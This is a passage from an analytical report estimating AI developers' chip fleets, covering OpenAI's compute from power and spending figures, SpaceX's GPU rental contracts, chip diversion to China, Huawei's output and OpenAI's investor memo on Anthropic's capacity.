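| IT power or facility power | × 0.99 | × 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Other errors in OpenAI's figure | × 1.04 | × 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Resulting IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |

The choice between IT power and facility power could make the largest difference to the estimate. Epoch AI puts a 90 percent chance on IT power, partly because the technology industry usually quotes that measure. It also finds the facility power result, just over 1 million H100e for OpenAI, surprisingly low, so its judgment of the result helps determine the input.

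To convert megawatts into chips, Epoch AI treats each year's growth in power as a separate purchase and assumes that it went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling shortly before. It does this because OpenAI mostly rents on multi-year contracts, so chips it rented in 2023 were probably still in use in 2025. The mix makes a large difference, because A100s supply only about 340 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI would have had 1.34 million H100e if all 1,950 MW had powered H100s, and 2.36 million if it had all powered GB200s.

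Epoch AI's chip mix gives 1.74 million H100e (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million), or about 890 per megawatt. The same method gives 384,000 for the end of 2024. OpenAI's power roughly tripled in 2025, but its compute rose 4.5 times because many of the new chips were Blackwells.

How many of them were Blackwells depends on the deployment lag. Epoch AI finds that uncertainty about the lag alone could lower the estimate by 17 percent or raise it by 16 percent.

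### OpenAI's compute from its spending

The second method estimates OpenAI's chip fleet from its cloud spending, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 total by a rental price would give roughly the average fleet for that year, which was smaller than the December fleet because OpenAI was adding chips quickly. To estimate the December fleet, an analyst first has to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of the year.

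If spending grew at a steady percentage rate, and g is the ratio of one year's total to the previous year's, then

year-end spending rate = annual total × g × ln(g) ÷ (g − 1)

Here g is 16.3 ÷ 6.8 = 2.40, so the formula gives a rate at the end of 2025 of 1.5 times that year's total, or about $24.5 billion a year. Dividing by g gives $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024.

The next step is to divide the rate by a price, but OpenAI's prices are not public. Rents for H100s on one-year contracts fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis's surveys put longer contracts at $1.30 an hour for an H100, $1.60 for an H200, $3.30 for a GB200 and $3.96 for a GB300. Since a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, its price is also $1.30 per H100e-hour. OpenAI would have been paying a mix of old and new prices.

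| Price per H100e-hour | H100e at the end of 2024 | H100e at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | 896,000 | 2.15 million |
| $1.70 | 685,000 | 1.64 million |
| $2.00 | 582,000 | 1.40 million |
| $2.30 | 506,000 | 1.21 million |
| $3.00 | 388,000 | 0.93 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. With steady growth, that median corresponds to a rate of about $1.70 an hour. The median is only 6 percent below the estimate from power, but the table shows that the gap between the spending and power methods depends heavily on the hourly rate. At the August 2025 rate of $1.30, the spending method gives 23 percent more than the power method, and at $2.00 it gives 20 percent less. The close match makes the power estimate more believable but doesn't confirm it to within 6 percent.

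The spending method gives 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024, 32% more than the 384,000 from the power method. The 90% intervals overlap (297,000 to 773,000 for spending and 276,000 to 485,000 for power), but the spending median is above the top of the power interval.

Part of the problem is the spending figure, which came from investor documents that journalists saw, according to Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's 2024 costs. OpenAI prepared the documents in September 2024, so its figures for the last quarter were projections. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and got a total of $6.8 billion. Without the doubling, the total is $5.8 billion. At $2.30 an hour, the same calculation then gives about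 462,000 H100e, which removes over a third of the gap.

The year-end rate is also less certain for 2024. OpenAI may have added most of its 2025 capacity late in the year, in which case it was spending less than $10.2 billion a year at the start of 2025. At $2.30 an hour, the 384,000 H100e from the power method would cost $7.7 billion a year. Prices were falling quickly, so a developer that had signed long contracts in 2023 could still have been paying close to $3 an hour, which would bring the two methods' estimates closer together.

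Rounding in OpenAI's power figures matters more for 2024, since 50 MW is 8 percent of that year's 0.6 GW but less than 3 percent of the 1.9 GW for 2025. If the 2024 figure were really 650 MW, the power estimate would rise only to about 416,000 chips. Epoch AI prefers the power method for both years because OpenAI stated its power directly and the spending method needs more assumptions. That seems right for 2024, where the main spending figure is partly a guess.

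### SpaceX's contract with Google

A contract that SpaceX signed with Google in June 2026 shows what happens when an analyst uses an old price. According to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*, Google agreed to pay that sum from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, with processors, memory and other components. A month has about 730 hours, so at the August 2025 rate of $3.30 per GB200-hour the fee would imply

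$920 million ÷ 730 ÷ $3.30 ≈ 382,000 chips

The estimate is 3.5 times the real number. Using the GB300 price of $3.96 per GPU-hour still gives 318,000 GPUs. Google is paying about $11.46 per GPU-hour.

SpaceX charged Anthropic much less per chip than it charged Google. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic roughly 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, according to Fortune (2026), which works out to $5.27 per GPU-hour. Some of the difference comes from the type of chip. Anthropic's contract covers Colossus 1, which has mostly Hoppers, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Epoch AI presumes that Google's chips are Blackwells. If Anthropic's chips outside Colossus 1 are also Blackwells, Anthropic pays about $3.32 per H100e-hour and Google about $4.53. Both rates are more than double the $1.30 to $1.60 of August 2025.

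Two contracts from one seller can't show how much rents rose across the market. Google wanted the chips quickly, describing them as "bridge capacity" for its business customers, and got a short commitment. SpaceX was renting out a large block of chips it already had. A developer on a five-year contract signed in 2025 would not have paid these prices.

OpenAI clearly was not paying those prices on most of its fleet. Epoch AI cites testimony in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 computing bill at $50 billion. At $4.53 per H100e-hour, that sum would rent an average of 1.26 million H100e, fewer than OpenAI probably had at the start of the year. At $1.70, it would rent 3.4 million. Without knowing how much of a developer's fleet is on old contracts, an outsider can no longer infer much about its compute from 2026 spending alone.

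SpaceX also rents chips to Reflection AI, a startup that develops models, for $150 million a month. An analyst who knew only the fee would estimate about 18,000 chips at Google's price, 39,000 at Anthropic's and 62,000 at the August 2025 rate for a GB200.

capefearadvisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, puts the Google contract at about $30.4 billion over 33 months but points out that its terms commit Google to less. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. If Google gave notice as soon as it could, it would stop paying around the end of March 2027, after six months and about $5.5 billion, less than a fifth of the total.

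SpaceX was to add the chips through September at a reduced fee. If it missed the 30 September deadline, Google could leave after a one-month grace period or keep the chips that had arrived. Virginia Business reported that if Google kept them, the fee would fall in proportion, so $690 million a month would mean 82,500 chips. Kowalski (2026) wrote in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* in late November that Google was already paying $920 million a month, which suggests that SpaceX delivered all the chips.

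SpaceX did not say which data center Google would use. The 110,000 Blackwells in the deal are equivalent to about 278,000 H100e, as much compute as all of Colossus 1. The Next Web compared the deal to about half of what Anthropic rents there, which is true only of the number of chips. Anyone estimating the compute of SpaceX's own AI lab has to subtract these chips, and anyone estimating Google's has to add them, although Google does not own them and its capital spending on chips does not include them.

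### Finding unnamed tenants in company accounts

Companies often have to disclose when a few customers account for much of their revenue, but they don't have to name them. Analysts can sometimes identify a customer from its size and history. "Customer A" provided 72 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and 45 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft has long been CoreWeave's dominant customer, so Epoch AI takes Customer A to be Microsoft.

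Microsoft's payments to CoreWeave hardly changed as its share of CoreWeave's revenue fell from 72 to 45 percent. It paid about $3.7 billion in 2025, an average of $920 million a quarter, and then about $900 million in early 2026. Its share fell because CoreWeave's total revenue grew. A customer's share is therefore a poor guide to its compute until an analyst multiplies it by the company's revenue.

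The customer may not be the developer that uses the chips, either. Microsoft can use CoreWeave's chips for its own products or rent them to someone else, and CoreWeave's revenue is the same in both cases. The second-largest customer's spending is easier to interpret if that customer is OpenAI. Its 20 percent share of CoreWeave's $2 billion in quarterly revenue comes to $1.6 billion a year, enough to rent 114,000 to 140,000 H100e at $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. OpenAI signed $22 billion of contracts with CoreWeave in 2025. If those run for five years, which SemiAnalysis calls typical, they average $4.4 billion a year, so CoreWeave would still have had most of the promised capacity to deliver in early 2026.

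Nvidia gave a more indirect clue in its annual report for the year that ended in January 2026, writing that a "meaningful amount" of its revenue came from "one AI research and deployment company" buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. US companies often separately disclose customers that account for at least 10 percent of revenue, but Nvidia's wording doesn't make clear whether this company reached that level.

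A share of around 10 percent would fit the power estimate. OpenAI's fleet grew by about 1.36 million H100e in 2025, which would be about 540,000 chips if they were all GB200s. Complete racks cost a little under $50,000 per chip, so the total would be up to $27 billion, or 13 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue of around $200 billion. Server makers kept some of that money, and some of the chips were Hoppers, so the true share could differ by several points. Nvidia's note makes a much smaller estimate for OpenAI harder to believe, but it isn't precise enough to separate 1.5 million H100e from 2 million.

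SpaceX's first results as a public company contain a similar note, which says that an unnamed "Customer B" provided 19.5 percent of revenue. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* takes this customer to be Anthropic. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion the next quarter. Three months at Anthropic's full fee would be $3.75 billion, or about half of that. The rest included revenue from SpaceX's own AI products and those of Cursor, a coding company it had bought, so an analyst who converted all $7.6 billion into rented chips would overestimate Anthropic's fleet there by roughly a factor of two. Google was also not yet paying its full fee that quarter.

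An analyst can use a cloud company's contract backlog to detect a new tenant before that tenant pays anything. The increase in the backlog plus the revenue earned from old contracts roughly equals the value of newly signed contracts. If a backlog rose from $100 billion to $130 billion in a quarter when the company delivered $5 billion of earlier contracts, it signed about $35 billion of new ones. Few customers could account for an increase that large, and a press report or a developer's own announcement can identify which one did.

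That method is less reliable for Oracle. OpenAI is its largest cloud customer, but Oracle has also rented chips to ByteDance and xAI, and Meta reportedly agreed to a $20 billion deal with it. Assigning all of a rise in Oracle's backlog to OpenAI would credit OpenAI with other companies' chips. Microsoft's backlog is even harder to use, because Microsoft sells capacity to both OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as ordinary cloud services and software to many other businesses. Even when an analyst identifies the customer correctly, the backlog covers years of future service. CoreWeave's 2025 contracts with OpenAI and its $14.2 billion contract with Meta total $36 billion, seven times its revenue that year.

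### When one deal appears several times

Several companies may announce the same chips. A chip supplier announces a sale, a cloud company announces a contract, the developer announces its new capacity, and a landlord may announce the lease of the building. Adding these announcements together would count one data center up to four times.

Adding up OpenAI's 2025 deals risks counting the same capacity twice. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* added up agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave and got more than 20 GW, which would cost about $1 trillion at the $50 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI's executives estimated. But Oracle and CoreWeave run data centers that need the kind of chips Nvidia and AMD make, so a gigawatt of Nvidia chips in an Oracle building could count toward both agreements. Unless the companies say that their gigawatts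 are separate, the true total could be well below 20 GW.

The money can overlap too. Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which OpenAI could then spend on Nvidia's chips. An analyst who added the investment to the chip purchases would count the same dollars twice. Even without any overlap, 20 GW was more than ten times the capacity OpenAI expected to have running at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about $12 billion in annual revenue to pay for it.

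Meta's contracts pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Its reported deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius add up to about $47 billion. Meta separately disclosed that it had signed $40 billion of cloud contracts in October 2025. Epoch AI can't tell how much the two totals overlap. Press reports on the CoreWeave and Oracle deals appeared in late September, so those deals may well be part of the $40 billion, but Google reportedly signed in August. Adding the two totals gives $87 billion, which could be almost twice the real sum.

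Meta's accounts provide an upper limit on its contracted cloud spending that doesn't depend on matching deals across announcements, because a contract announced twice appears in them only once. At the end of 2025, Meta reported about $30 billion of non-cancellable commitments due in 2026, falling to around $20 billion a year by 2029 and 2030. These totals include purchases other than cloud services, so they are far above the $7 billion to $8 billion a year from the known deals.

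The same precaution works for chips. An analyst can start with one total for the developer, such as OpenAI's 1.9 GW, and use the contracts only to work out who supplies that capacity. An analyst can't simply add CoreWeave's 781,000 H100e to OpenAI's 1.74 million, because both figures include some of the same chips. OpenAI rents some of CoreWeave's chips directly and may use others through Microsoft.

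## 2024 to 2026: chips in China that sales records miss

Chinese developers get computing power from chips that Nvidia sells officially, smuggled chips, data centers abroad and Huawei. Only the official sales appear in accounts that outsiders can convert into chip counts.

### Nvidia's official sales

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's official sales to China separately for each type of chip. It thinks Chinese customers bought 10 to 20 percent of all A100s before export rules stopped those sales in October 2022. Nvidia never published revenue for the A800 or H800, so Epoch AI estimates their sales from what Chinese customers spent at the time. For the H20, which followed in 2024, it can use reported revenue.

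China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States restricted that chip too, in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI counts them as about 220,000 H100e. At 0.15 H100e per H20, the number of chips was

220,000 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.47 million

at roughly $12,000 each. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts legal deliveries to China at roughly one million Nvidia GPUs in 2024. If they were all H20s, they supplied about 150,000 H100e.

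Epoch AI's median estimate for all official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100 equivalents, about half of CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025. The method has small sources of error, such as about $500 million of H20s that Nvidia sold to a customer outside China. Epoch AI considers this amount negligible.

The total could rise quickly if H200s arrive in large numbers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began to review applications to sell such chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The conditions in the Federal Register allow a supplier to send China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. IFP reports that 250,000 H200s had been made for China before Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity to newer chips. These would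 add more than 60 percent to the official total, but Nvidia had shipped none of them by the end of January. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock that month, though some may have been meant for other buyers.

### Estimates of diverted chips

Diverted chips are sold to one declared buyer or country but end up with another, against export rules. Nvidia's revenue includes them, so they are already in the world total of 20 million H100e, but the records list them under the wrong owner. Epoch AI thinks most passed through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies, and it assumes that none of the chips it assigns to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI were diverted to China.

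Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first detailed estimate of the number of AI chips diverted to China in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were diverted in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI gives their 90% interval as 20,000 to 800,000. Their model adds many small purchases through resellers to a few large ones through cloud companies, with the number and size of orders based on press reports where possible.

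Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among sellers who stated how many they had in stock, listings averaged around 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for bare cards, which implied about 100,000 H100s in all. They call this data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

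According to Allen's written testimony to the House science committee, reporters at The Information found eight smuggling networks in mid-2024, each of which showed evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million implies a price of $50,000 per chip. At that price, eight deals of $100 million come to 16,000 H100s. If the smugglers' evidence was genuine, this makes the very bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range unlikely, but it is little help in judging whether the total was 50,000 or 500,000.

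Epoch AI estimated the total for 2024 and 2025 together, and approached it from both ends of the trade. The first calculation starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legitimate supply chain:

diverted compute = compute in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of all diversion that becomes known

The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89 percent. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips reached China, along with half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest. That leaves about 191,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's typical allowance of 20 percent for inaccurate reports lowers it to 153,000. The result then depends mostly on how much diversion ever becomes known:

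| Share that becomes known | Diverted compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million H100e |
| 25% | 612,000 H100e |
| 80% | 191,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's full model gives a median of about 530,000 for this side, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the simplified version comes fairly close. Its central detection rate of 25 percent is based partly on analogy with tax evasion, where about 25 percent is detected, and corporate fraud, where 33 percent is. Epoch AI argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier deals. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

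The second calculation starts with vendors inside China. Epoch AI follows Grunewald and Fist in assuming that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, 75 vendors handling 1,600 chips each would handle 120,000 in total. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 82 percent of diverted chips pass through such vendors, which would put the total number of diverted chips at about 146,000. For the two years together, this calculation gives 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

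Averaging the two sides, with more weight on the first, gives Epoch AI's published median of 660,000 H100e and 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The averaging makes the interval narrower than either side's own, which is justified only if their errors are independent. But several cases appear on both lists, and the Financial Times report of over $1 billion in restricted chip sales in China between April and July 2025 may include some of the servers in the Supermicro case. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

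Epoch AI also compares its results with the earlier estimates. In the table, the earlier estimate for 2024 is from Grunewald and Fist, and the others are from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100e (90% interval) | Epoch AI, H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
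| 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI counts 23 percent more chips than Zakaria but 47 percent more compute, because it assumes that about half the chips diverted in 2025 were Blackwells. The agreement on chip numbers is weak support for any of the estimates, because Zakaria built on Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from Grunewald and Fist.

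Customs data is more independent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. By Epoch AI's figures, the Supermicro servers cost about $17,700 per H100e. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of similar servers, Malaysia alone would account for about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. Some of the gap may come from ordinary servers, or from the two customs services classifying the same goods differently.

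Tracing individual shipments has uncovered much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses trade and corporate records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or half a percent of the amount in the Supermicro case. The group also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

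None of these estimates divides the diverted chips among developers, so even an exact national total would not show how many went to DeepSeek rather than its competitors.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. Epoch AI converts the whole sum into roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. But the only amount that prosecutors explicitly say reached China is $510 million of servers, in April and May 2025, which would be about 29,000 H100e at the same price per H100e. Prosecutors also wrote that most of the servers ordered by the intermediary company went to China, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

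The contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant. The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and the co-founder's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Ron Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). The guilty plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish whether 29,000 or 141,000 H100e reached China.

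Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 through November 2025. Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e, since most seem to have been Blackwells. They may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia didn't count, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

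The usual check against capital spending can miss almost all of the hardware at a company like Megaspeed. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). At the average price of its imports, $3 billion would buy about 89,000 GPUs. Yet its 2024 cash flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investments. Supplier credit could explain the difference, because a company can record equipment as an asset before paying for it.

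The Department of Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company denies breaking export rules. Police in Singapore found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over server purchases, but they are still investigating the company and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

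In late November Commerce put Megaspeed and six affiliated companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, over concerns about diversion to China (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Suppliers now need a license to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and Commerce will refuse by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, so the listing doesn't confirm that the missing 50,000 chips were diverted.

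The total for all diversion is more likely than not to exceed 300,000 H100e, given the customs gap and the guilty plea, but Epoch AI seems too confident in considering this almost certain. The conclusion depends heavily on two cases whose amounts no court has tested. If only the $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China and none of Megaspeed's missing chips did, the known cases would add up to about 59,000 H100e. A detection rate of 25 percent would then give a total of 236,000.

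### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese developer can also use restricted chips by renting them in a foreign data center. ByteDance, for example, rents an undisclosed number of chips from Oracle, and Epoch AI counts them as Oracle's. Epoch AI's diversion estimate also leaves out rented chips, because they never enter China.

The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets an upper limit on Chinese rentals by counting the chips that anyone could rent. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 through 2025, it counts about 9 million as available to rent. The limit is very loose, since OpenAI and other American customers rent much of that supply. But if Chinese companies rented just one-twentieth of the 9 million, records of sales to China would miss 450,000 H100e, more than all of Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022.

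Renting of this kind was generally legal until November 2026, by Epoch AI's reading of the rules, as long as it did not involve a prohibited use or a sanctioned customer. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the rules to stop remote access from being used to get around limits on shipments, as it explains in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule covers several other countries too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations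 per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100 that is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

so the threshold is equal to about 758 H100s, or 300 GB200s. Four standard Blackwell racks would stay just below it and a fifth would cross it. Data centers that share their workloads count as one. Operators already providing more than this amount have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a license.

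The law firm calls some of the government's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal contestable. It also notes that exporters now need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations there.

License applications could give the US government its first systematic record of large compute rentals to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that the government could not know how China was using American compute unless cloud companies were required to identify their customers. Outside analysts may learn much less unless the government publishes the amounts.

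### Huawei's output

Nvidia's revenue doesn't include Huawei's accelerators, and Huawei doesn't publish unit sales. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 of the 910B and the newer 910C. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Later in 2025, SemiAnalysis argued that Huawei could make far more.

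Epoch AI's later figures fit the higher estimates better. It counted 132,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2025 alone. Huawei's chips of that generation were slower than an H100, so that count must represent more than 132,000 chips, which is at least two-thirds of Kessler's figure.

The national total leads to a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million H100e, excluding diverted and rented chips. Subtracting 400,000 for Nvidia leaves more than 600,000, nearly all of it Huawei's. Even if each of the 200,000 chips from 2024 had matched an H100, Huawei would have supplied about 400,000 H100e in other years, presumably most of it in 2025. That again implies roughly twice the output Kessler expected. However, Epoch AI's Huawei figures are also estimates, so the disagreement doesn't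 prove Kessler wrong.

Estimates differ partly in what they count as production. China's main foundry, SMIC, makes processor dies for Huawei, but TSMC also made many before it reported a possible breach of export rules in 2024. CNAS includes both sources in its estimate of China's compute and notes that US authorities were investigating TSMC's role. If Huawei had stockpiled TSMC's dies, it could finish more accelerators in 2025 than SMIC's factories could supply, and an estimate based only on SMIC's capacity would be too low. Each of Huawei's 910C accelerators contains two dies, so a stock of 400,000 dies would make only 200,000 accelerators.

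The United States also restricts the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, so Huawei's possible output is

the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

SemiAnalysis expected memory to become a tighter limit than dies once Huawei had used up the memory it bought before the restrictions. If so, a large stock of dies could raise output in 2025, but not for long. An analyst who thinks Huawei has more memory in reserve, or that Chinese suppliers will soon make enough, would forecast much higher output from the same number of dies.

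Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI compute, measured by rated speed. But that ranking leaves out diverted chips, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100e. Adding these to the 400,000 H100e that Nvidia sold officially would give China about 1.06 million H100e of Nvidia hardware and put Nvidia back in first place.

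## 2026: labs' estimates of each other, and the filings that tested them

Estimates of American labs' compute became much easier to test in 2026. In April, OpenAI gave its investors figures for Anthropic's capacity. SpaceX and Anthropic later published prospectuses, and OpenAI's audited accounts leaked to the press.

### OpenAI's memo about Anthropic

On 8 April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". taekim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI estimated Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. OpenAI compared these figures with its own 1.9 GW for 2025 and told investors that its lead was widening.

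OpenAI had reasons to make Anthropic look small. Both companies were preparing to go public, and two days earlier Anthropic had announced that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic had also just introduced Mythos, a more powerful model, to a few partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* describes the memo as a likely response to Mythos. Quartz reports that OpenAI pointed investors to an analysis suggesting Anthropic had restricted the model because it lacked the capacity to offer it more widely.

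Published accounts of the memo don't explain how OpenAI made its estimates, but it could have based the forecasts mostly on public announcements. In October 2025, Anthropic said a deal for Google's TPUs would bring "well over a gigawatt" online in 2026, as TechInformed reported. Adding that to 1.4 GW gives about 2.5 GW before any growth at Amazon or elsewhere. On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced several more gigawatts of TPUs starting in 2027, which Quartz puts at about 3.5 GW. Adding those to the 3 to 4 GW in OpenAI's estimates gives 6.5 to 7.5 GW, close to OpenAI's forecast for the end of 2027.

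OpenAI's 1.4 GW estimate for 2025 is harder to reconstruct, because Anthropic had not published a total. OpenAI could have started from Project Rainier, the group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic, and guessed the rest. OpenAI also rents from some of the same cloud companies as Anthropic, though there is no public evidence that they shared information about Anthropic's compute.

Some outlets soon presented OpenAI's estimate as Anthropic's own. When reporters asked Anthropic for comment, it gave no capacity figure and pointed them to its finance chief's remarks about the new Google deal. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* nevertheless said that Anthropic had "reported 1.4 gigawatts". In October, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeated a series from the construction newsletter Measured AI that starts at 1.4 GW in 2025 and doesn't mention OpenAI. Someone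 reading all of these could easily mistake one rival's estimate for several independent sources.

### From 1.4 gigawatts to 1.19 million H100e

Epoch AI based its estimate of Anthropic's compute on OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 GW. Because the figure came from a competitor, Epoch AI gave it a wide 90% interval, from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. The low end also accounts for most of the risk that OpenAI meant facility power.

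Epoch AI couldn't apply Nvidia's sales mix to the whole fleet, as it had for OpenAI, because Anthropic also used Trainiums and TPUs. It assumes that Trainium2 chips used 52 percent of Anthropic's power, with a 90% interval of 35 to 70 percent. They supply 754 H100e per megawatt, and Epoch AI uses 977 for everything else:

0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 861 H100e per megawatt

The full model gives 865 H100e per MW. At the median power of 1,377 MW, that comes to 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The chip mix affects the estimate much less than the power figure does. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the median only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e.

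Epoch AI checked the result against the Project Rainier sites. The Trainium2 chips at the Indiana campus supply 470,000 H100e and would draw about 610 MW at 871 watts each. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e, though Epoch AI is less sure that Anthropic was its only user. Together the two sites supplied up to 670,000 H100e. The remaining 520,000 or so would have to come from TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, which have no comparable count. The site figures rule out a very small fleet, but they are about as consistent with a total of 900,000 H100e as with 1.2 million.

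In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed the scale of the Trainium part of its fleet, writing that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips. One million would draw about 871 MW, or 63 percent of Epoch AI's median power estimate for the whole fleet. Using that share instead of the 52 percent Epoch AI assumed lowers the compute estimate by about 3 percent, to 1.15 million H100e. The Indiana campus was still growing in early 2026, so the share at the end of 2025 may have been closer to 52 percent.

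### Why spending gave a much lower figure

Anthropic had 74 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 measured by power, but only 42 percent measured by reported cloud spending ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion).

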